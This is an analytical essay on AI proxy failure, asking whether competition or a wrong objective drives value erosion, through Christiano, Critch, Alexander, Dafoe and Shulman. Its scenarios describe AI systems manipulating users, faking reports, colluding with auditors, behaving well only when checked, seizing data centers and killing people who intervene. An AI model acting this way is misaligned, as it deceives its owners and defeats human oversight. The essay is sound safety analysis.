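# Would a single coordinated actor still lose what it values by having AI optimize proxies?

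## The question and what counts as a single actor

Developers build most modern AI systems by choosing a score and adjusting the system until the score goes up. The score has to be measurable, and what developers want, such as a safe city or a good life, is often hard to measure, so they often use a stand-in that researchers call a proxy. The things people care about that the proxy leaves out are the unmeasured values. Optimizing a decent proxy moderately usually does some good. For example, a city that tries to reduce reported crime will probably prevent some real crime. Proxy failure happens when optimization continues until the loss in unmeasured values outweighs the gain from the proxy.

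Writers on AI safety disagree about what would cause this loss on a large scale. Some blame competition, because a company or country that holds back to protect something unmeasured loses ground to one that doesn't, so nobody holds back. Others blame the objective, which would be wrong even if the AI's owner had no rival. Both explanations predict much the same harm in a competitive world, so it is hard to tell them apart from observation. They predict different outcomes in an imagined world with a single coordinated actor, meaning a decision-maker whom no rival can displace.

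### Christiano's story

Much of the debate goes back to *What failure looks like*, a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), which starts from a difference between two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. This method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists several similar pairs, such as reported crime and crime actually prevented, or wealth on paper and real control over resources, where the first is easy to measure and the second is hard.

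People already find it easier to pursue a measured goal than the one they care about. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies as long as there is a signal to search on. In Part I of the post, Christiano describes a future in which police forces use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, and eventually the most effective methods are hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change something in the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

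For a while, people notice such problems and patch them by improving the proxy or forbidding the worst tricks. As the system grows more complicated, the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand that job to trial and error as well, which also ends up optimizing something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

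Competition plays a secondary role in this story. Christiano writes that some states may slow down sharply, but that they will then fall behind economically and militarily. This helps explain why nobody stops, but the gap between easy and hard goals doesn't depend on a rival. He also describes human reasoning as losing out to machine reasoning, though that kind of competition could take place inside a single organization. Andrew Critch, whose scenario has automated companies outcompeting one another at humanity's expense, puts far more weight on rivalry.

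Christiano also briefly addresses the single-actor case. His post assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy. He says fast enough progress would make such broad deployment less likely, but he thinks the basic problems would be the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world." This is an early claim that the harm would persist with a single actor, but he makes it in one sentence and gives no argument. The claim also covers the whole post, including Part II, which is about AI systems that seek influence, a different problem from optimizing a bad proxy. And a lab that has pulled ahead may still worry about its rivals. Christiano suggests a similar view in the comments, where he worries that talk of AI defeating a united humanity makes unity look "like a solution rather than a stopgap."

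### The test

Testing the disagreement requires names for the two possible causes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplied the usual terms for a wrong objective. The outer alignment problem is how to close the gap between the objective on which programmers train a system and the goal they had in mind. Outer misalignment means that this gap remains. The paper distinguishes this from the inner alignment problem, which arises when the trained system pursues something other than its training objective. A police AI that faithfully minimizes reported crime, its training objective, has a large outer alignment problem but no inner one.

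A coordination failure is an outcome that every actor would prefer to avoid but none can avoid alone. An arms race is the standard example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the broader term "structural risks" for harms that arise among many people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented.

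An AI system has one-to-one alignment when it reliably tries to do what its own user or owner wants. This is close to Christiano's definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He stresses "trying" because an aligned AI, like a willing human assistant, may still get things wrong. One-to-one alignment also doesn't guarantee that the request is sensible. A company might tell a perfectly willing AI to maximize profit, either because its managers have confused profit with what they want or because a rival will ruin them if they ask for anything else.

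The test is whether unmeasured values still erode when every rival is removed and the AI and its objective stay the same. If they erode exactly as before, competition wasn't needed for the harm. If the erosion stops, competition was needed, though a better objective might also have stopped it, since two causes can together do damage that neither would do alone. If the erosion only slows, the size of the change indicates how much of the harm depended on rivals.

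Competition may have picked the actor's objective. For example, a company might target only profit because it would have gone bankrupt with softer goals. Holding that target fixed throughout the test would hide part of competition's effect, so the objective should be fixed only at the start. An actor without rivals gains slack, the freedom to give up measured output without losing its place. Whether it uses that slack to change the target is part of the result.

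Removing rivals also changes things other than competitive pressure. The research group Forethought has looked at this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged Western project with several separate ones and finds that merging would change much else.

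Removing competition could also change how fast a project moves. Rival projects have a reason to hurry, which can make their work less safe, while a lone project could spend longer testing its objective before having an AI optimize it. If the lone project then did less harm, the reason might be the extra testing time rather than its new freedom to sacrifice output. It is unclear whether a lone project would be faster or slower, since pooling all Western computing power could speed up the work and bureaucracy could slow it down.

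Without rivals, an actor would face less outside criticism, because competing projects have the expertise and motive to scrutinize one another's systems and expose malpractice. A lone actor might therefore do badly because nobody tells it what is going wrong. If the harm continued after the rivals left, an observer could wrongly conclude that competition had never mattered.

Power would shift too. Forethought expects a single project to have far more resources than any one of several projects would, and less reason to sell its best systems to others. If ordinary people ended up worse off, it might simply be because nobody in charge needed to care about them.

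### Failing by one's own standards

That last outcome could be terrible without being proxy failure, which means failing by one's own standards. A proxy has failed if the actor, seeing the full result, would give up some of the proxy's gain. Suppose a dictator has an AI maximize public praise for the government, and the result is frightened subjects who praise it on cue. If the dictator wanted loyalty, the proxy has failed. If the dictator only ever wanted the praise, this is abuse of power rather than proxy failure, however miserable the subjects are. A monopolist that overcharges because its owners want the money is a milder case of such abuse.

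Reducing proxy failure can make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI as separate catastrophic risks. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more likely, though they think some approaches could in principle avoid this. As an AI gets better at giving its owner what the owner really wants, proxy failure will tend to decrease, but a bad owner will tend to become more dangerous. Counting all harm under a single actor as evidence about proxies will therefore give the wrong answer.

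A dictator's wants are easier to identify than an organization's. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is so well aligned and organized internally that an AI system could model it as one human. They say that when a real institution meets that standard is an open research question. If a government's stated purpose is the welfare of its citizens, harm to them looks like failure by the government's own standards, unless its officials in fact want something else, in which case the harm looks like abuse.

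### Four single actors

"No rivals" also means different things for different actors, and most of them still feel pressure from somewhere.

A monopoly firm has no competitors, but its customers can buy less, and it is still subject to a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers which kind of organization could use the first AGI to gain de facto rule over the world, and judges a private company the least likely to succeed. The company's government starts out with much more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force if it becomes too strong. So a monopolist that keeps optimizing its proxy may still be under pressure to do so, from shareholders or officials rather than competitors.

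A world government has no state above it, but it still has to keep its citizens content, and its agencies fight over budgets. The same note from Forethought gives an example of rivalry inside such a body. Suppose a coalition of countries runs the first AGI project, the project grows into a world government, and every person gets one vote. Whichever member country grew its population fastest could then seize power, and after AGI a country might grow very quickly by using digital citizens or artificial wombs. The note recommends fixed voting weights for this reason. Population is the proxy here, and the contest over it is internal competition, meaning rivalry for reward among the parts of one actor, which would continue even if the actor had no outside rivals.

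Critch and Krueger argue that a world with one powerful AI system controlled by one stakeholder probably wouldn't stay that way for long, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control, the creators might disagree about how to use the system, selling copies would be profitable, and other research groups would try to replicate the system.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether the future belongs to one dominant AI or to many, offers a rule of thumb for how large a lead an AI needs to achieve lasting dominance by improving itself. The lead must be much longer than the time the AI takes to double its capability. The essay estimates that training a successor model takes three to six months, so a developer six months ahead would get through only one or two generations before the others caught up, too few to leave it without rivals. The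 essay acknowledges, however, that an AI might find quicker ways to improve than full retraining. Merging projects doesn't necessarily eliminate rivals either, since a single Western project would still face competition from China.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton comes closest to what the test requires. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The concept covers more than world government. A world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could qualify. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

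According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. If values erode under a singleton, the cause can't be a coordination failure among independent powers at the top, because there are none. The cause could still be the objective, or rivalry further down, since Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A badly run state today may also lose people to emigration or find a model for reform in a more successful neighbor. A singleton has no neighbors, so neither could happen. No one has ever observed a singleton, so the evidence has to come from monopolies, governments and laboratories, with some allowance for the pressures each of them still faces.

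### What hangs on the answer

If competition causes most of the damage, the best remedies are agreements, such as treaties, shared safety standards, or perhaps a merger of the leading projects. Critch and Krueger cite one precedent, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But if the objective causes most of the damage, a treaty that ended the race tomorrow would leave each AI pursuing the same wrong objective. The treaty would give people useful time, but they would still need to find a better objective.

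Different people would have to carry out these remedies. Shah and colleagues classify AI risks by the kind of fix that would work. A developer can address misalignment with better oversight and training. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, so Shah and colleagues leave them out of the paper's scope, though they warn that competitive pressure could start a race to the bottom on safety.

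A wrong diagnosis could also encourage a harmful merger. Forethought's best guess in 2024, which it called very uncertain, was that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A merger looks more attractive if it would also remove the main cause of proxy failure. But if a single actor would lose what it values anyway, merging would create the risk of concentrated power and bring little benefit except some extra time.

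Work on objectives can make agreements more useful, so the choice between them isn't entirely either/or. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers learn to align models to arbitrary training targets, governments could hold those models to fuzzy specifications. A regulator could then ask for something closer to "prevent crime" without first reducing it to a count of reported crimes.

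## The view that competition is the cause

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for blaming competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about why societies keep arrangements that everyone in them hates. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander takes the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem and uses it for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

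In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and have plenty of time to make art. They multiply until the island can't feed any more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, even if none of them dislikes it, and any sect that tries to bring it back goes extinct.

Alexander sees the same pattern among clothing manufacturers. An owner may want to pay workers more, but that would mean raising prices and losing customers to cheaper rivals. The other owners may feel the same way, yet none can raise wages without a guarantee that the rest will follow. More generally, when people compete on one measure and somebody finds a way to do better on it by giving up something else, the others have to do the same or drop out. Once they have all done so, their relative positions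 are the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

He gives four reasons why this hasn't already destroyed everything people value. Spare resources let people do things that don't help them compete. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since starving workers get little done. Companies and politicians often win by giving customers and voters what they want. And people can coordinate by adopting laws or customs and punishing whoever breaks them.

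Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, for example, has to grow coffee that Americans like and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, so its profit is a decent proxy for some of what these people want. If the owners discover a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers sick, profit is no longer a good proxy for the customers' interests. If somebody invents a coffee-picking robot, profit is no longer a good proxy for the workers' interests either. Competition then forces the owners to use both.

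The argument only works for values that are a handicap in competition. Beren Millidge's keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025) points out that Alexander assumes human values aren't evolutionarily "fit". Some clearly are, as when carmakers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander also assumes completely selfish competitors, and that even 95 percent selfishness would give a much happier result. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* focuses on what he considers the hardest case, in which good values compete with "locust-like" ones that favor only growth and consuming resources. Competition probably threatens unmeasured values more than most, because customers can't pay extra for something they can't check.

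### An actor above the competition

Someone in charge of all the clothing manufacturers could order them to raise wages. Governments do give such orders, but Alexander notes that they compete too. Officials compete for votes, and countries compete for business by cutting taxes and regulations. He considers absolute monarchy as a way out, because a monarch who had permanently beaten all competitors would be "an unincentivized incentivizer," able to set the rules without having to win anything. But the monarch might be a tyrant like Stalin, and real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials happy. Even a well-run country would still face foreign armies and foreign goods, however hard it tried to keep them out.

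Alexander therefore wants a "Gardener" for the entire universe. He thinks this could be a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is far enough ahead of everyone else to suppress competition permanently.

Such a gardener would be a singleton. Bostrom lists several problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers may not be able to. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonize space. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that without a singleton, colonizers would burn up the resources they were racing to claim. A singleton could also stop evolution from pushing a population in a terrible direction, by changing which traits help its members survive and multiply. On Alexander's island, for example, it could limit births so that rats who make art still get enough to eat. A singleton could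 therefore deal with rivalry among its own subjects as well as rivalry between powers.

### Value erosion

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) describes the same mechanism more soberly. He generalizes the familiar worry that a race leads developers to cut corners on safety. Whenever a value trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest, competitive pressure can lead decision-makers to sacrifice the value. He calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

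Dafoe uses a simple game to illustrate how strong the pressure can be. Two players keep raising the risk until one of them backs down. Under standard assumptions, each player can be expected to bear a loss equal to a third of the prize's value. Suppose a country's leader thinks that winning the AI race would be as much better than the status quo as the status quo is better than nuclear war. Dafoe calculates that this leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. With no opponent, the leader would get the prize without taking any of that risk.

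It is difficult for an actor with an opponent to refuse an advantageous technology. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that when one group adopts such a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

One of Dafoe's examples shows how hard it is to tell real competitive pressure from an excuse. Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This may be true, but a company that wants to avoid a breakup has a reason to mention foreign rivals whether or not they affect how it behaves.

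Another objection is that people have become much richer and freer during centuries of fierce economic and military competition. Dafoe replies that life didn't obviously improve after the invention of farming. He thinks the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labor more productive, so powerful countries needed educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could reverse this if it replaces workers more than it helps them, and if governments no longer need their citizens' support. The reply is plausible, but it means that competition is harmful only under some conditions, because on Dafoe's own account it may have helped for two hundred years to protect the things he fears it will now erode.

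### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes what this could look like with advanced AI. "Multipolar" means a world with several powerful actors rather than one. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause.

In the first story, tech companies sell software that recommends profitable business decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, and companies begin to automate management, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, make deals with each other much faster than people can. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each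 company's goal is, roughly, to maximize production in its industry.

Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers get so many cheap goods that it is almost impossible to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary for daily life, to shut down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

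Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's goals will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance.

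Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one company wouldn't stop the production web.

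According to Critch, competitive pressure keeps the web on course by acting as a control loop, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. Slow producers disappear and fast ones grow, regardless of which companies they are. If this is right, removing the rivals removes the control loop. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained under the username tkgilbert that it draws attention to the structure of a market, including whether it has monopolies, rather than to what particular firms do. The same managers with the same software could therefore produce a different outcome under a different structure.

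Critch is sure that a single actor could also cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, but he thinks this is more likely with several powers, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. In the comments on his post, he gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of AI this century until humanity went extinct. He gave at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. These numbers depend partly on how likely he thinks each kind of world is, so they don't settle whether competition is the cause.

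### The dropped check-ins

The story doesn't make clear why a company whose AI listens to its board would end up doing things the board hates, but Critch suggests a mechanism in the comments. At first, regular check-ins with the board keep the automated chief executive's decisions closer to what the members want. The board then realizes that these meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, so it tells the chief executive to do more and more without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to strike a deal. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

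A made-up example shows why the board gives in. Suppose the board values the company at 100 and what the check-ins protect at 20, and the check-ins reduce output by an amount worth 5. If the other companies have dropped their check-ins, a board that keeps its own might have a 30 percent chance of losing the company, an expected loss of 30. Keeping the check-ins then means losing 35 to protect 20, so the board drops them. If every company kept its check-ins, each board would lose only 5 to protect 20, and all the boards would be better off. But a company that secretly broke an agreement to keep them could take its rivals' customers, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

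A board without rivals doesn't need an agreement. The check-ins still cost it 5, but it can no longer lose the company by being slow, so it keeps them.

The other steps in the production web also depend on rivals, some more than others. A monopolist would probably still buy the management software, because it saves money. But it could try the software in one department first and keep human managers wherever the results were poor. It could also wait for a human-run bank to process a payment, since nobody else would close the deal in the meantime. Countries relax their regulations because companies can move elsewhere, which they could not do under a world government.

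The difference is greatest when board members start to worry. In Critch's scenario, a company that slows down loses business to the others, which carry on without it. A sole producer that slows down gives up some output, but the damage decreases. Its board would probably still automate a great deal, but more slowly, and it could stop when a check-in revealed something alarming.

Christiano replied in the comments that a chief executive that drifts so far from its board's wishes is simply misaligned, which would put much of the blame back on the AI.

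### What the view predicts

If competition is the main cause, the loss of unmeasured values should slow greatly once the rivals are gone. The actor would probably bring back check-ins, accept lower output, and eventually replace the proxy with something closer to what it wants. Some loss could continue, because people make mistakes even without competitors.

The view also implies that the damage should increase with the intensity of competition, so a secure monopoly should sacrifice less than a company that is barely surviving. In a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms join the race to AGI, which fits this prediction. If the view is right, competitors should also be willing to accept limits that bind everyone else. A company that rejected such a deal, even with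 reliable enforcement, would probably be a willing participant in the race.

The weakest premise is that an actor with slack would use it to protect unmeasured values. Some evidence supports this premise. Alexander, borrowing a phrase from Hanson, calls the present a "dream time" in which resources are plentiful enough for people to spend them on art, music and philosophy. People do spend a lot on these things, though they bring no competitive advantage. But people know when they are enjoying music, whereas a board that receives excellent production figures may not know what it is losing. A check-in only helps if the board's members can tell that something is wrong.

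Supporters of this view also give reasons to doubt it. Dafoe says that policymakers arguably focus too much on GDP, and that social media companies have optimized too hard for engagement. He presents both as cases of people pursuing whatever their tools let them see, and a monopolist could have the same tools. He also notes that value erosion is gradual, which leaves time to notice it but may mean that nobody gives it enough attention until it is too late.

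Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so a singleton that can solve a problem may not want to. Alexander also fears a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and turns everything into paper clips. His gardener is an improvement only because he stipulates that it shares human values.

In the check-ins example, the outcome depends on the board valuing the meetings at 20. If the board can't see what the meetings protect, it might value them at only 3, and it would then drop them to save 5 even if it had no competitors.

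## The view that the wrong objective is the cause

People who blame the objective think most owners of advanced AI will be like the board that can't see what its check-ins protect. Even when the owner has no rival, an AI that gets better at raising its score finds more ways to do so at the expense of whatever the score leaves out. The owner judges the results by similar measurements, so everything seems to be improving.

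Christiano gives his most detailed version of this argument in a second story, published soon after Critch's. In it, people learn early on that sloppily trained AI cheats. An AI financial adviser puts its clients' money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still sound cheerful. People fix these problems fairly easily, by penalizing the adviser when a fraud is discovered later and by checking on the city with satellites. The machines learn to avoid anything that will look bad next year as well as anything that looks bad today.

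Each fix improves the measurement, but the machines still pursue only good measurements. The economy becomes too complicated for people to follow, and machines take over building the sensors and auditing the auditors. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find scary stories always finds some. People can't tell which are true, so they stop listening. Eventually machines seize the data centers, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano says every machine in the story is misaligned, and that none of them was trying to help people but failing because of how the others behaved.

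Christiano's story includes rivals, so it isn't a clean test of what would happen under a single actor. For a long time people could still shut the whole system down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano lists a strong and competent world government among the things that could have prevented the disaster. A single actor wouldn't have to keep going for fear of China. But the early frauds, the patched measurements and the useless watchdogs don't depend on a second country. A world government that trained its machines in the same way would still have to decide to stop while all its reports were excellent.

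Christiano expects alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story and the outcome to be better, though he also expects society to handle AI less competently.

### Whose fault is the production web?

When Critch published the production web scenario in March 2021, several researchers replied that he had misidentified the cause of the disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the machines in the story weren't aligned with their users and owners. If so, the disaster would result from the familiar problem of getting one AI to serve one owner.

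Kosoy agreed that a world with several powers has extra problems. AI systems that faithfully serve different people might ruin something they all share, and a safe AI might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But Kosoy didn't see either problem in Critch's scenario.

Critch asked whether Kosoy blamed the wrong objective only because things ended badly, or because a particular machine had made a decision its owner would have hated. The question is fair because an arms race can end badly even if every general does exactly what his government wants.

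Christiano asked why a company would aim to maximize production if its AI served its shareholders. Such a company would still automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could. Competition can explain all of this, since it can force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine how they use the proceeds. The company would then have enormous resources, which it would use for whatever its shareholders wanted.

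He found the ending even harder to explain. The machines still get their electricity and new factories while people run out of food and oxygen. An AI that cared about its owners would presumably work as hard to secure their oxygen as its own power supply. It would also have explained to the board, long before then, where things were heading.

Critch's own text supports Christiano on this point. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that came out of training for productive business practices. Machines with such objectives would be misaligned in any market.

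Another commenter objected that companies don't serve their shareholders today either. They try to raise the value of their shares, which is a proxy for what shareholders want. In the commenter's examples, a company might raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, by trapping and then exploiting customers who include some of its shareholders, or by destroying a competitor whose shares the same people also own. A monopoly would have no competitor to destroy, but it could still do the other two, so at least part of the gap between share prices and shareholders' interests has nothing to do with rivals.

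### Critch's answers

Critch first answered that Christiano treats alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. A system can be very well aligned but not perfectly so, and small defects compound. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is almost zero.

If every decision preserves 99.99 percent of what the owner wanted, 99 percent remains after a hundred decisions, 37 percent after ten thousand, and effectively nothing after a million. This assumes that the losses compound and that nobody ever corrects them. If the board restored full alignment after every thousand decisions, alignment would never fall below about 90 percent. Critch considered that a well-aligned system might correct itself toward perfect alignment over time, but he doubted that this would happen reliably.

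The compounding argument also does little to support Critch's side, because a monopolist's AI makes millions of decisions too. Competition matters here only if it stops people from making the corrections, as it does in Critch's example of the board that gives up its check-ins to keep pace. That is why the two researchers ended up arguing about that example.

Critch described the automated chief executive as aligned enough to keep the board "locally happy" with its decisions, given the competition it faced. Christiano called this a paradigm case of misalignment. If alignment research made no progress, he would expect an AI to keep its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. He thought that if an AI behaves well only when someone is checking, the fault lies with the AI.

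A commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can put the AI back on course in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and Critch is right to blame whatever made the board skip the meeting. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, the AI was already badly misaligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market. This seems to be their main factual disagreement, and it matters for a single actor too, because a monopolist has time for a two-day meeting, but having no competitors wouldn't help it do a check-in that is beyond human ability.

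Critch also answered that the real failure is in the bargaining between the boards. Kosoy replied that owners with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that are better at making deals. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose a deal, since each could foresee the problem.

Critch then described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency and power develops within one of them. It makes that culture more productive, so the other culture copies it. The changes are too small for the leaders to call a meeting about. The two subcultures cooperate with each other more easily than the larger cultures do, because their goals are simpler.

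Christiano didn't see why American and Chinese factories would cooperate. If the American factories shared their best methods for free, they would lose money, and competitors would drive them out of business. An American factory that charges for its methods is doing what America wants. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this doesn't explain why they could make such deals when their owners couldn't. Unless there is a reason, bargaining is a weak explanation for why well-aligned machines would kill everyone.

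Kosoy and Christiano therefore have the stronger argument about Critch's original scenario. Its machines are misaligned, and aligned ones would probably have prevented the ending. But the disaster may also have required competition, because a misaligned machine may do little damage if its owner can take the time to supervise it. Critch writes in the post that making the machines care about people and reducing competitive pressure are both valuable and arguably both necessary.

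Another of Christiano's replies comes closer to showing that a single actor would fail. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on alignment for commercial reasons. Christiano doubted that this would make their systems safe enough, because people will often be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seems to do a good job and passes the best audits humans can understand. A monopolist could be just as satisfied. It would face less pressure to use the system everywhere, but it would have no obvious reason to hold back.

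### Advisers to a few powers

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term consequences of advanced AI, argued that aligned AI would also solve much of the coordination problem. Economic power is so concentrated that only a few governments would have to agree before they could force everyone else to slow down. By the figures he gave in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. The AI and chip industries were even more concentrated.

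These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that honest and very capable AI advisers would tell them that an unregulated race was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. In 2025 people still disagreed about whether aligned AI would give good warnings, but a leader who received one would have a strong selfish reason to act on it.

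Critch asked whether this meant that America and China would not race to the bottom. Shulman said that they might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He was claiming only that Critch's outcome, with its competing boards, is hard to get unless alignment fails badly for both the companies and the governments. He also said his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers could prevent it.

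Another participant objected that AI could be loyal but incompetent. Leaders might hand over military decisions to well-meaning systems that are bad at bargaining. The systems might sincerely tell their leaders that automatic threats were safe, then make threats that set off a war. Shulman thought that AI powerful enough to be given this job would probably be able to predict the danger. The objector was less sure, because leaders might see that the AI was excellent at other things and assume it was good at bargaining too. This is a gap in Shulman's argument, but having no rivals would greatly reduce this danger, since a singleton has nobody to threaten.

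Shulman's argument supports the view that alignment would prevent most of the harm. But he also wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so his argument doesn't imply that competition is irrelevant.

### How fast competition works by itself

Christiano played down competition partly because he thinks it has its effects very slowly when protecting values takes few resources. Suppose everyone else saves and invests 99 percent of their income, while one family saves 95 percent and spends the rest on things it cares about. Christiano said that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the family's share of it will have fallen by about half.

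If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall in the family's share is closer to a third. The family's growth rate is then 95/99 of everyone else's, so while the others' wealth grows by a factor of 10,000, the family's grows by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. This leaves the family with 69 percent of its original share. Christiano's figure is closer to correct if everyone's wealth doubles in each period and the family then spends 5 percent of all it owns, rather than of its income, while the others spend 1 percent. In that case the family loses about 43 percent of its share.

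Either way, competition has done very little damage. The family is thousands of times richer and spends thousands of times as much on what it cares about. It has lost some influence relative to other people, but under the first assumption the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the family's share fell by half.

However, the result is quite sensitive to how much the family spends. The table uses the first assumption, with everyone else saving 99 percent.

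| Family's saving rate | Growth in its wealth | Part of its original share left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the world's saving rate at about 25 percent. A society that kept saving at that rate among people who saved 99 percent would become ten times richer but lose nearly all its influence. But once its income had grown 75-fold, it could spend 1 percent of it instead of 75 percent and live as well as it did at the start. Christiano also noted that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving rates would.

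Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years of advanced AI, when ruthless companies might quickly overtake everyone else. The savings example can't rule this out, because in it people whose savings grow more slowly still keep what they own. In the check-ins example, a slow company risked losing everything at once, which is much worse than growing a few percent more slowly. Christiano himself said that competition would most obviously cause harm through war or a race to grab territory in space.

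Shulman had earlier argued that even a race through space needn't destroy much value. He imagined one civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can copy the second's strategy and start creating happy people after it has claimed its territory. Its probes need to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman thought might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

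Robin Hanson replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It also works only for values that can be postponed until the race is over, and privacy and a decent childhood can't be. Someone also has to write the probe's instructions, and a probe can carry a bad description of happiness as easily as a good one. So if Shulman is right about the speed, getting the objective right matters more than winning the race.

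### Does Christiano's argument need competition?

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that AI would amplify existing pressures toward easily measured goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in an essay about risks from narrow AI, initially took these pressures to be mainly economic and political competition. For example, a company that refused to let AI maximize its profits might go bankrupt.

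Ngo thought these pressures were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve. Police forces and government departments barely responded to public opinion, and politicians didn't try very hard to raise GDP. AI would also make society richer, and a rich society can tolerate inefficiency.

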